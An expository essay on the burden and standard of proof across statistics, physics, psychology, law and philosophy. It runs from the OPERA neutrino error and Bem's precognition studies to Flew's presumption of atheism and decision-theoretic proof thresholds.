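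Psychologists and economists have had a similar argument about a much lower standard of proof. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, with results between the two counting only as "suggestive". In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, this would cut the false positives from 45 to four or five. But a study with 80% power at 0.05 has only about 50% at 0.005, so researchers would miss about 50 of the 100 true hypotheses instead of 20 unless they recruited about 70% more participants.

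Daniel Lakens and 87 co-authors replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that no single threshold suits every study, and that researchers should choose their own and defend the choice before they see the data. This is close to Neyman and Pearson's view. The American Statistical Association had also declined to recommend a universal threshold in 2016. Under the proposal, researchers must justify their threshold as well as their claim. The proposal also assumes that scientists should weigh the consequences of their errors, which some philosophers dispute. A fixed threshold is cruder, but a journal editor can see at once whether a result meets it.

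### A loose cable at six sigma

No statistical threshold protects researchers from faulty equipment. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists had timed more than 15,000 neutrinos over the 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, according to CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011). The statistical uncertainty, from limited data, was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the systematic uncertainty, from the equipment and method, was 7.4. Combined, they come to about 10 nanoseconds, so the result was about six sigma from the speed of light.

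More data would have made the mistaken result look stronger. That autumn the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses but the same timing system, and about 20 neutrinos gave the same result. Unlimited data would have eliminated the statistical uncertainty and raised the result to about 8.2 sigma. Lyons later suggested requiring more than eight sigma for a claim that neutrinos travel faster than light, and the mistaken result would have met that standard too.

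Over the winter the team found that an optical cable was not properly connected to the experiment's master clock. The bad connection delayed the timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early, though a clock that ran slightly fast partly offset the error. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) put the difference at 6.5 nanoseconds, which is within the uncertainty. The team also used cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector to establish that the fault had lasted from August 2008 to December 2011, and so had affected all the neutrino data in the same way.

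*Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) points out that a significance threshold is not meant to compensate for errors like this. Lyons passes on a more useful check from the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to calculate how much the systematic uncertainty would have to grow to reduce the result to five sigma. For OPERA, an increase from 7.4 to 10 nanoseconds would have been enough.

The physicists avoided a false discovery because they doubted the result and wanted someone else to measure it. The original press release, CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), said that earlier tests of relativity made a real violation unlikely, and called for independent measurements. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, reported seven neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. Those seven were stronger evidence than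 OPERA's 15,000 because they were timed independently.

### Extraordinary claims

CERN was following the maxim "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous on television in 1980. Sagan borrowed it from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who had published a version in 1978, according to the essay *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* The idea goes back at least to the 18th century, when David Hume argued that someone who hears of a miracle should ask whether it would be more miraculous for the witness to be wrong.

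In Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds, and extraordinary evidence has a likelihood ratio high enough to overcome them. The standard of proof can be the same for every claim, as in Lord Hoffmann's example of the lioness and the Alsatian. A fixed significance threshold ignores the prior, so *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) criticizes the use of five sigma for everything as a violation of the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

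The psychologist Daryl Bem provided a test case in 2011, when a leading journal published nine of his experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense the future. In one, 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the picture's position only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. The nine experiments had more than 1,000 participants in all, and eight gave significant results, each of which met Bem's burden of proof by the ordinary rules of psychology.

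Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues replied that the evidence was far too weak for such an improbable claim, and that psychologists should change their rules. Bem and two statisticians answered that, on reasonable assumptions about the size of the effect, his data were more than 13,000 times as probable with precognition as without it. If they were right, someone who had put the chance of precognition at one in a million would now put it at about 1.3%, while someone who had started at one in a thousand would put it at about 93% and would think Bem had proved his case.

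The maxim can't settle which of these two people is right, because each must justify their prior. CERN could point to many earlier tests of relativity. A sceptic who starts with a prior of exactly zero has made the claim impossible to prove.

Another problem with the figure of 13,000 is that it compares precognition only with pure chance. It leaves out the possibility that choices made while collecting and analysing the data inflated the results, which has a much higher prior probability than precognition. OPERA's result had the same weakness, since ruling out chance did not rule out a loose cable. Later experiments did not reproduce Bem's results. In 2012 Jeff Galak and colleagues found no effect in seven experiments with 3,289 participants. In 2023 a group of laboratories repeated Bem's curtain experiment with more than 2,000 people, who were right 49.9% of the time.

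Truzzi thought that sceptics could have a burden of proof too. He wrote in 1987 that someone who says only that a claim is unproved has nothing to prove, but a critic who says that a result was an artefact is making a claim and must support it. In 2004 the crew of a Mexican military aircraft photographed strange lights near Campeche. Various experts confidently attributed them to meteor fragments, plasma or weather balloons, but the investigator Robert Sheaffer found that they were flares from oil wells. The experts had good reason to doubt that the lights were alien spacecraft, but that doubt was not evidence for their own explanations.

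### Proving that there is no difference

Someone who claims that an effect does not exist also needs evidence, and a non-significant result from a small study is not enough. Under the ordinary test, a manufacturer that studied only ten people could miss real harm from a solvent and report that it found none.

An equivalence test puts the burden on whoever claims "no difference". The researchers first state the smallest difference that would matter. Their null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and they have to reject both possibilities. In practice, they check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits. A small study gives a wide interval, which makes their claim harder to support.

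Makers of generic drugs have to meet this kind of test. American regulators generally require the 90% confidence interval for the amount of drug absorbed, as a percentage of the original product's, to lie between 80% and 125%. A generic with an estimate of 100% will fail if its interval runs from 75% to 133%.

Dale shows that researchers cannot confirm in this way that a difference is exactly zero, because a confidence interval has some width and so always includes other values. They can only confirm that the difference lies within a range. A Bayesian can get around this by giving exactly zero its own probability before seeing the data, which seems reasonable for precognition.

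Confidence intervals also allow for the undecided researcher, because they can confirm a hypothesis, reject it or do neither. Dale finds this researcher missing from the comparison with a criminal trial. In the blood survey of people exposed to the dry-cleaning solvent PCE, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.2 to 8.2. Suppose that a manufacturer had to show that PCE raises the odds of liver fibrosis by less than 25%. The survey would be inconclusive, because its interval includes values on both sides of 1.25, even though the association is statistically significant. Much depends on who chooses the limit, since a manufacturer that could set it at 10 would "prove" the solvent harmless with the same data.

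### Who has to explain a failed replication

Researchers who repeat a published study often do not get the same result, and the original researchers and the replicators can then each ask the other for an explanation. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. With each paper weighted equally, 49% of the replications gave a significant result in the original direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which generally had larger samples.

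Selective publication probably explains part of the drop. In 200 of the papers that the team examined more fully, 89.6% of the reported results were significant. With 80% power, the conventional minimum, only 80% of results would be expected to be significant even if every hypothesis tested were true. Either the original studies had much more power than that, or many non-significant results went unreported.

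The original researchers may reply that the replicators changed something important. Tyner and colleagues imagine repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour in which participants responded to President Obama. A replicator could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the effect occurred. By Truzzi's rule, an original researcher who says that the change of president removed the effect and a replicator who says that the original result was a fluke have each made a new claim and should test it. A failed replication may be a false negative, Tyner and colleagues write, and a successful one may repeat the original study's mistake, as OPERA's second measurement did.

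It can even be unclear whether a replication failed. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their data and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such measures by simulation and found that none was reliably conclusive with samples of the usual size, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. When he combined each pair and corrected for bias in the original, the estimated effect was much closer to the replication's. Even so, he could reject "no effect" in 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method. An author whose study fails to replicate may therefore still be right that an effect exists, but loses the presumption that it is as large as first published.

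The burden is clearer when a second team reanalyses the same data, because changed circumstances, such as a new president, cannot explain a different result. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce the results of 64 recent articles in the journal *Psychological Science*. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, mostly because they could not reconstruct how the original authors had cleaned the data and decided which observations to exclude. Only the original authors know that, so they should have to explain it.

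## Philosophical arguments about who must defend a claim

Judges can look up which side must prove a claim, and journal editors can follow a convention, but there is no established rule for arguments about whether God exists, so philosophers have proposed their own. Most of these rules excuse one side from proving anything until the other has made its case, and the philosopher proposing the rule is usually on the excused side.

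### A burden on whoever affirms

In *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley has two characters argue about whether matter exists independently of any mind. Hylas believes that it does. He admits that he can give no good reason, but he sees nothing absurd in the idea and means to go on believing it until he hears good reasons not to. Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, replies that someone else might think it reasonable that "the proof should lie on him who holds the affirmative". He later says that seeing no reason to believe that something exists is reason enough for him not to believe it. He also argues that the idea of matter contradicts itself, and if he is right, he has met the burden of proof whichever of them had it.

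Bertrand Russell defended a similar rule in a 1952 essay, in a passage that Humanists UK's *Russell's teapot* reprints. He imagined claiming that a china teapot too small for any telescope to detect orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but it would be nonsense to add that nobody was therefore entitled to doubt it. The example is a good answer to people who defend a belief by saying that nobody can disprove it, but it is weaker support for the rule that whoever affirms must prove. People are confident there is no such teapot because they know where teapots come from, so the example depends partly on how implausible the claim is.

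In *The Presumption of Atheism* (1972), the philosopher Antony Flew turned the rule into a procedure for debates about God. By an "atheist" he meant anyone who is not a theist, including someone who has not yet accepted that the word "God" makes sense. He wanted every debate to start from this position, which he called negative atheism to distinguish it from the positive claim that there is no God. A theist would have to explain what the word means, in a way that could apply to something real, and then give a sufficient reason, though not necessarily a logical proof, to think that it does.

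Flew modelled his procedure on the presumption of innocence. He stressed that a presumption is a starting point and does not assume any answer. A welfare office that makes applicants prove their entitlement is not assuming that most of them are cheats. If somebody proved that God exists, the proof would defeat the presumption of atheism without showing that it had been the wrong starting point. Similarly, the conviction of the murderer George Joseph Smith did not show that the court should have presumed him guilty.

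Michael Scriven, another atheist, went further. He wrote in 1966 that atheism is "obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence", a line that Dare and Kingsbury quote in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008). According to Copan's *The Presumptuousness of Atheism*, Scriven also compared the lack of evidence for God to the lack of evidence for Santa Claus. Copan, who writes as a Christian, objects that the failure of every argument for God would not show that atheism is true. This objection does not affect Flew, because his negative atheist asserts nothing, but for the same reason Flew's presumption does not support the claim that there is no God. Scriven does need an answer to Copan, and he has one only if a God would have left evidence that people should have found by now.

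A more general difficulty is that anyone can restate an affirmation as a denial. A critic who says that the solvent PCE harms the liver is affirming something, but so is a manufacturer who says that PCE is safe. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, point out that saying something with a certain property exists is logically the same as denying that everything lacks that property. Their historical example is harder to dismiss as wordplay. Historians make a positive claim when they say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, but they have produced so much evidence for it that the burden is now on anyone who denies it.

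Flew knew about this problem and admitted that, with a little ingenuity, a debating society could word either side's view as the motion. He therefore reinterpreted the old legal maxim to mean that the burden falls on the side proposing the motion, since the other side has nothing to attack until it has heard a case. He also admitted that this does not settle which side should propose. In a criminal court the presumption of innocence settles it, because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. It is far from obvious that wrongly believing in God is a worse mistake than wrongly not believing. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that wrongly not believing is worse, because unbelievers would be risking hell.

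The comparison with a trial therefore gives Flew a procedure but no reason to assign the theist the prosecutor's role. *Rethinking the presumption of atheism* (2018) also concludes that the analogy fails. Flew's claim that belief in God needs some sufficient reason is more defensible, but the belief that there is no God needs one too. Odoj (2014), in *Is "The Presumption of Atheism" in Fact a Neutral Procedure?*, adds that the strength of evidence a belief needs depends on the circumstances of the person who holds it.

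The rule that whoever affirms a claim must prove it is still of some practical use for claims about what exists. One captured ghost would prove that ghosts exist, but proving that no alien spacecraft ever visits the Earth would require watching the whole planet indefinitely. This difference depends on how hard it is to search, not on whether the claim is worded as a negative. Pigliucci and Boudry remark that they could easily prove that they were not carrying a million dollars, presumably by emptying their pockets.

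### A burden on whoever challenges the accepted view

Hylas defended his belief in matter partly on the ground that he already held it. Richard Whately, the Archbishop of Dublin, made something like this a general rule in *Elements of Rhetoric*, a textbook that had reached its fifth edition by 1836. In a passage quoted by Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (2013), Whately says that a view with a presumption in its favour has a "pre-occupation of the ground" and stands until somebody brings a sufficient reason against it. It need not be the more probable view. He compared defenders of such a view to a garrison that is safe inside its fort but may lose if it marches out to fight in the open. A debater who doesn't have to prove anything should therefore volunteer arguments carefully, because weak ones can make a secure position look doubtful.

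Thomas Reid, an 18th-century Scottish philosopher, defended a narrower version. He thought that philosophers and ordinary people share certain principles that need no proof, and that everyone considers a person who denies them a lunatic or lacking in common sense. On Dare and Kingsbury's reading, Reid held that such beliefs are justified until someone shows otherwise. He would have protected the belief in an external world, but not every established opinion or institution.

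It can be hard to tell which view is the common-sense one, and Berkeley claimed that his was too. His spokesman Philonous suggests asking a gardener why he thinks a cherry tree exists, and predicts that the gardener will say he sees and feels it. Philonous thinks that ordinary people have never believed in an imperceptible substance behind the tree, and that philosophers invented it. On this view, Hylas is challenging common sense by defending that substance, so the burden of proof is on him.

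The accepted view also depends on the audience. The conference paper *Burden Of Proof* (1998) examines French television debates about astrology, parapsychology and UFOs. It starts from the rule that whoever challenges the accepted view has to do the arguing, so a person who says that 2 + 2 = 5 has to defend it. But an audience of astrologers would accept different views from a general audience. The debaters seemed to understand this, because they spent much of their time arguing over which view was already accepted. The parapsychologist Yves Lignon said that researchers around the world had carried out hundreds of thousands of successful experiments, and he challenged an opponent to say where Lignon's own experiments had gone wrong. If viewers believed him, the sceptic was now challenging the accepted view and had to do the arguing.

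Russell's essay contains the simplest reply to Whately and Reid. He wrote that if ancient books described the teapot and schools taught children about it, people would think that anyone who doubted it was eccentric. He thought that nobody who had studied history could believe that a widespread belief must have something reasonable about it. Whately's rule still makes sense for institutions, since people cannot constantly argue about whether to keep the laws they have. But the fact that people held a belief first is no reason to think it true, although they may have collected evidence for it since then.

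### A burden on whoever makes the less plausible claim

Pigliucci and Boudry, who focus mainly on disputes between sceptics and believers in the paranormal, base the burden of proof on plausibility. In Bayesian terms, the side whose claim has the lower prior probability has to produce the evidence. They call this an *evidential burden*. A hypothesis that requires more kinds of things to exist usually starts with a heavier burden because it can be wrong in more ways, although good evidence can overcome that.

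They contrast this evidential burden with a *prudential burden*, which depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do. If a scientist is merely curious whether a food additive is harmful, a mistake in either direction is equally bad, and the burden is purely evidential. A health official has to consider that approving a harmful additive may do more damage than banning a harmless one. People who design smoke alarms also worry more about false negatives, so they accept some false alarms, whereas criminal courts worry more about convicting innocent people.

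Every prudential burden of proof depends partly on evidence. Before deciding what precautions to take against cancer from mobile phones, people should ask how plausible it is that the phones' low-energy radiation causes cancer. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that people who consider only how bad the harm would be could end up unable to adopt any policy. But when two claims are equally plausible, a difference in how much harm an error would do can be enough to put the burden on one of them. People can also invent the harms. Pascal's argument assumes that God punishes unbelievers, but a God might instead congratulate sceptics on their critical thinking.

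Pigliucci and Boudry also adopt a distinction between global and local burdens. The *global burden* concerns the main claim in a dispute and stays with the same side throughout. *Local burdens* concern particular steps in the argument and can shift between the sides. In a trial, a lawyer who says a witness has financial ties to the defendant must support that claim, regardless of which side has to prove the case as a whole. Similarly, someone who says climate scientists agree with one another only to protect their funding has to show it.

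Their account of climate change does not quite fit the distinction. They say that the global burden used to be on scientists who claimed that humans were warming the planet and has now shifted to the sceptics, but a burden that stays fixed for a whole discussion cannot shift during it. The best way to reconcile the two statements is to say that the evidence ended one discussion, and that anyone who reopens the question starts a new one with the odds against them.

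Local burdens explain why a sceptic sometimes has less to prove than one might expect. Advocates of intelligent design claim that some biological systems are too intricate to have evolved. A biologist can answer that claim by describing a possible evolutionary pathway, even without evidence that evolution took it, because the claim is that no such pathway is possible. Truzzi's rule about critics would apply only if the biologist went on to say that evolution did take that pathway.

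Plausibility can't settle who has the burden of proof if everyone judges it privately. Pigliucci and Boudry imagine a ufologist who has read so many reports that he now thinks any unexplained sighting is probably an alien spacecraft, and so believes he has nothing left to prove. They reply that priors should come from shared background knowledge, which in practice usually means the agreement of the relevant experts. Most astronomers think that life elsewhere is quite plausible but that a visit to Earth is extremely unlikely, so the ufologist has the burden. If the experts have no view, the burden probably falls on whoever makes the new claim.

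The ufologist could answer that ufologists are the experts on UFOs and agree with one another. Pigliucci and Boudry say that ufologists have not persuaded other scientists that they have any expertise, whereas scientists in different fields recognise each other's. In their view, the relevant experts are the people already inside "the established club".

This lets established experts decide who may join them, because they both set how strong a newcomer's evidence must be and judge whether it is strong enough. The doctors who dismissed the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers had plenty of expertise. Pigliucci and Boudry's partial defence is that no prior should be exactly zero or one, so evidence can always change it. They think, for example, that there may now be enough evidence of a limited benefit from acupuncture for sceptics to reconsider rejecting it outright. But examples of experts changing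 their minds only show that they can, not how often they resist a correct idea or for how long.

### When a lack of evidence is evidence

An argument from ignorance treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it. Pigliucci and Boudry show that such an argument is not always a fallacy, so its form alone cannot make it one. Senator Joseph McCarthy argued unreasonably when he accused an American of Communist sympathies because nothing in the files disproved them. A biologist who assumes that a newly discovered species uses DNA, because nothing suggests otherwise, makes a reasonable argument of the same form.

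How strongly missing evidence counts against a claim depends on how likely that evidence would have been if the claim were true. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a search would turn up evidence nine times out of ten if the claim were true and never if it were false. If the search finds nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 10 under Bayes' rule, a probability of about 9%. If the search would succeed only one time in ten even if the claim were true, finding nothing lowers the odds only to 9 to 10, a probability of about 47%, which is slightly below the starting 50%.

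Gaps in the fossil record are like the weak search. Fossils form only in rare conditions, so biologists expect many intermediate species to be missing even though evolution is true. The lack of evidence for alien visits is more like the strong search, because decades of landings by massive spacecraft should have produced some physical trace or at least a clear photograph. Medical researchers would also probably have detected *qi*, the energy that acupuncturists say flows through the body, if it existed.

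Pigliucci and Boudry describe how such an argument should go if both sides start on equal terms. The sceptic explains why a certain kind of evidence should exist if the claim were true. The believer must then either produce that evidence or give an independent reason not to expect it. Some ufologists say that governments have hidden the evidence, but that is not an independent reason, because they adopted it to explain why the evidence is missing.

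Their treatment of McCarthy is less convincing. They object mainly that falsely accusing an innocent person is worse than missing a real Communist, and they concede that McCarthy might have weighed those errors differently. His argument also fails their own test. Hardly anybody's file contains proof that they are not a Communist, so the lack of such proof was not evidence against anyone.

Courts seem to use arguments from ignorance routinely, since a party who fails to prove a claim loses. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) recounts a dispute about this between two American writers, Gaskins and Allen. Gaskins saw the legal burden of proof as a shadowy device that had encouraged people to argue in public that they must be right because nobody could prove them wrong. Allen replied that courts have to decide cases without certain knowledge, and that they announce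 the standard of proof in advance. Allen's defence works for courts because a verdict is a decision about what to do. It would not justify treating an acquittal as proof that the accused was innocent.

### Whether inquiry needs unequal burdens

Dare and Kingsbury think all these rules mistakenly assume that one side of an argument normally has a heavier burden than the other. They define a burden as a rational requirement to argue for a position or provide evidence for it, and a heavier burden as a requirement to do this better than one's opponent. They argue that people may set unequal burdens only where doing so serves the purpose of the activity, and that unequal burdens usually do not help when the purpose is to find the truth.

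Their simplest case is formal debating. A debating association in Auckland forbids adjudicators to penalise a team for an error of fact or logic unless the other team points it out. That rule makes sense in a contest of skill, but nobody who wanted to know whether the motion was true would ignore an error they had noticed.

Law is a harder case, since courts do care who committed the crime. Dare and Kingsbury reply that a court can presume innocence without believing that the accused is probably innocent, because the presumption is a decision about how to treat him. They also point out that courts refuse to hear some evidence. Police in New Zealand searched Chris Fowlie and found marijuana in his pocket. The judge ruled that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. Dare and Kingsbury argue that a court concerned mainly with the truth could have used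 the evidence and recommended proceedings against the police.

Safety has a similar effect outside the courts. A handyman arrives to clean the gutters of a two-storey house and finds his ladder is too short. The owner offers his own and says it is safe. Dare and Kingsbury agree that the owner should have to show this, but they think the reason is that a fall would be worse for the handyman than leaving the gutters dirty, not that the owner made the claim.

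Criminal courts sometimes sacrifice truth to protect rights, but this does not explain every legal burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the burden decides the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced, and a court that cared only about the truth would still need a rule for such cases.

Philosophers and scientists who find an inconsistency in their own theory should mention it, whereas a lawyer may keep quiet about a weakness in a client's case. If researchers treat a theory as the default, they hold it to a lower standard than its rivals and are slower to notice if it is false.

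Dare and Kingsbury hold that a newcomer with a strange theory must meet the same standard as defenders of the established one. Many scientists would object that the newcomer obviously has more to prove. Dare and Kingsbury agree that the newcomer has more work to do, because defenders of the established theory did their share earlier and can now point to the results.

They allow for two exceptions in which unequal burdens help people find the truth. The buyer of a used car generally has to find out what is wrong with it, even though the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to hide its faults and the buyer has a motive to look for them. Most governments put the burden of proof for income tax on the taxpayer, who has the records. If the taxpayer does not prove their taxable income, the tax office's assessment stands.

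These exceptions conflict. One puts the burden on the party with a motive to find the truth, and the other on the party with the evidence, who may well have a motive to hide it, so someone has to find out which works better in each case. The exceptions may also be common in science. Researchers who alone know how they cleaned their data are in the taxpayer's position. Galileo's argument was closer to the used-car rule. He said that before the Church condemned a claim about nature, the people who thought it false should have to show that nobody had rigorously proved it, because they would find the flaws in an argument more easily than people who already accepted it.

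### Having reasons and giving them

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster think Dare and Kingsbury are right about one kind of burden and wrong about another. An *attitudinal burden* is a requirement to have enough evidence for one's view. A *dialectical burden* is a requirement to present evidence in the course of reasoning or discussion. Similarly, a foreigner in the United States may need to have a visa for the whole visit but only sometimes has to show it. People can discharge a dialectical burden or pass it to someone else, but they can do neither with an attitudinal burden, because a person who has enough evidence still needs to have it.

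The three philosophers argue that attitudinal burdens are unequal only when one possible mistake would be worse than the other. The handyman needs good evidence that the ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that the ladder is unsafe. A driver who is late for an appointment and comes to an unexpected fork in the road needs equally strong evidence for going left or right, because either mistake would be equally bad. They say the same is true of someone who only wants to know the truth, because whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.

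That last step needs another assumption. The probabilities of a claim and its denial always add up to 100%, but a person could still demand 99% before accepting one and only 60% before accepting the other. Physicists do something like this when they require five sigma to announce a particle and 95% confidence to rule one out. Aijaz and colleagues could answer that physicists are trying to avoid wasted research as well as find the truth. But if that second aim is enough to make the inquiry impure, pure inquiry may be rare, and they decline to say how common it is.

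One philosophical argument is that dialectical burdens are often unequal even when everyone wants only the truth, because people have limited time. If someone remarks that dinosaurs are extinct, asking for evidence would waste time, but anyone who denied it would have to explain why. Someone who says that the Crimean War was faked also has to offer some reason before others look into it. These are rules of thumb. If a sensational rumour is spreading quickly, it may be better to rebut it at once than to wait for the people spreading it to produce evidence.

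The burden also depends on whom the discussion is meant to convince. A man once told the pianist Edward Steuermann that he had written an essay proving that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said he did so himself, and the man called him a liar. Onlookers who wanted to learn the truth could take the word of a great pianist, but to reach agreement with his critic, Steuermann had to provide evidence, which he could easily have done at a piano.

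The distinction clarifies some familiar claims, such as the philosopher William Lycan's 2003 claim that a theorist who calls something impossible, when it is not obviously so, owes an argument. He might mean that people may believe a thing to be possible without evidence, which Aijaz and colleagues call very controversial. His claim is much easier to accept if he means that philosophers should treat the thing as possible for now, and need not look for further support until somebody offers a new reason against it.

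### Which disagreements are about words

Suppose a new theory is 10% probable on the evidence so far, and wrongly accepting it would be as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Pigliucci and Boudry would put the burden on its supporters. Dare and Kingsbury would say that both sides have the same burden and that the established side has already done more to meet it. Aijaz and colleagues would say that the attitudinal burden is equal but the dialectical burden is not. They could all agree about what the supporters have to do and disagree only about whether to call it a heavier burden. The prior odds are 1 to 9, so to make the theory more likely than not, its supporters need evidence that is more than nine times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false.

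There may be slightly more to the dispute between Dare and Kingsbury and their critics. Aijaz and colleagues assume that Dare and Kingsbury mean attitudinal burdens, but Dare and Kingsbury write of *providing* reasons, which sounds dialectical. Taken literally, their view would require an astronomer who says that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles to provide evidence, while Aijaz and colleagues would usually excuse her. But Dare and Kingsbury would let her point to evidence others have collected, so the two sides disagree about little more than whether she must cite it.

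Berkeley's characters Hylas and Philonous have a real disagreement about whether a person may hold a belief without any evidence for it. Reid need not side with Hylas, who thinks a person may. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that for Reid common sense may itself be a kind of evidence. He and Berkeley could then agree that belief needs evidence but disagree about whether common sense supplies it.

Pigliucci and Boudry also disagree with Dare and Kingsbury about expert consensus. Pigliucci and Boudry use it to set prior probabilities, while Dare and Kingsbury say it is only shorthand for the evidence behind it, not evidence itself. Each view suits different people. Somebody who cannot follow the astronomy, such as a typical television viewer, has good reason to give weight to what most astronomers think. Astronomers who are arguing with one another or reviewing a colleague's paper should cite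 the observations, because citing their own agreement as well would count those observations twice.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the idea of a burden means much outside institutions. The blog post *Burden of Proof* (2010), a reply to Pigliucci, calls it a figure of speech there, because an ordinary argument has no referee and no agreed way of winning. The people arguing would have to agree on a rule first. But *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* discusses an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore that needs much less structure. One person wants a friend to invest in his property, and another advises her against it. She will invest only if she becomes convinced that it would be profitable. If she stays in doubt, she keeps her money and the first person has failed, so the burden is on him. The burden exists because she has a decision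 to make and a course of action she will follow if she remains undecided, even though nobody agreed to a rule. Two people arguing about the teapot have no such default, because they have no decision to make.

The most practically important disagreement is over whether unequal burdens help people find the truth. Dare and Kingsbury think such burdens usually protect the favoured view from criticism. Aijaz and colleagues think unequal dialectical burdens save time that people can spend on better questions. Both effects are plausible and could occur in the same dispute, but neither paper measures them.

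## Decision models of how much proof to demand, and from whom

In 1968, the law professor John Kaplan used decision theory to derive a standard of proof by comparing the harms of the two kinds of mistake, a comparison Justice Harlan also made in *Winship* two years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* sets out the derivation in a few lines of algebra.

### A threshold from the costs of error

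Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that a claim is true. Someone who accepts the claim will be wrong with probability 1 − p, and someone who rejects it will be wrong with probability p. Multiplying each probability by the harm that the mistake would do gives the expected cost of each decision:

expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

expected cost of rejecting = p × cost of a false negative

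Accepting the claim is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which works out to:

accept if p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, the balance of probabilities. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

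The ratio also determines how much harder one side's task is than the other's. At a threshold of 0.91, the accused wins unless the probability of innocence falls below 9%. If a false negative is the worse mistake, the threshold falls below 0.5 and whoever denies the claim has the harder task. Prudential burdens rest on this calculation. For example, someone who thinks that missing a fire is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should leave the building at a 5% chance of fire.

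The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 0.91. With this threshold, the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how likely the defendants are to be guilty, and need not be ten to one. Suppose the court tries 100 defendants. If each is 95% likely to be guilty, it will convict them all, and can expect five wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. If each is only 90% likely to be guilty, it will acquit them all and free about 90 guilty people. A court that only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible should use a threshold of 0.5, whoever the defendants are.

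### Rules that change what people do

The formula takes the defendant's conduct as given. Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, objects in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the main purpose of law is to influence conduct before anyone gets to court. A factory manager thinking of dumping toxic waste in a river will consider the chance of having to pay for it, and so will a manager whose discharge is harmless but looks suspicious. If courts require less evidence, the first manager is more likely to obey the law, but the second may give up something useful. Kaplow calls these effects deterrence and chilling. At the best threshold, a slight change in the evidence required would gain as much from one effect as it lost from the other.

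In his model, people act if they stand to gain more than the expected sanction. The expected sanction is the chance that the authorities notice the act, times the chance that a court finds the person liable, times the size of the penalty. Suppose a slightly lower evidence threshold raises the expected sanction for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110. If each act would have done 300 of harm, society gains about 195 per act prevented, which is the harm minus the person's forgone gain of roughly 105.

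Courts sometimes mistake harmless acts for harmful ones, so the expected sanction for a harmless act also rises, for example from 10 to 12. People who would have gained between 10 and 12 no longer act, and society loses about 11 each time. Those are Kaplow's figures, and the net result depends on how many acts of each kind are deterred. If the lower threshold prevents 100 harmful acts and 500 harmless ones, society gains 19,500 and loses 5,500. If it prevents 100 harmful acts and 2,000 harmless ones, the loss is 22,000, which exceeds the gain, and the court should not have lowered the threshold.

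This calculation does not use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. The best threshold could therefore correspond to a probability well above or below 50%, and no single probability would be right for every kind of case. A low threshold makes sense where the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and few useful activities resemble it.

A stricter standard of proof could even increase wrongful convictions, because it weakens deterrence, which leads to more crimes, more investigations and more innocent suspects. Suppose 1,000 crimes a year lead to 20 wrongful convictions, or 2% of crimes, and a stricter standard reduces that rate to 1.5%. Wrongful convictions will still rise if crime increases by more than a third. That would be a very large increase, so the effect is perhaps not common.

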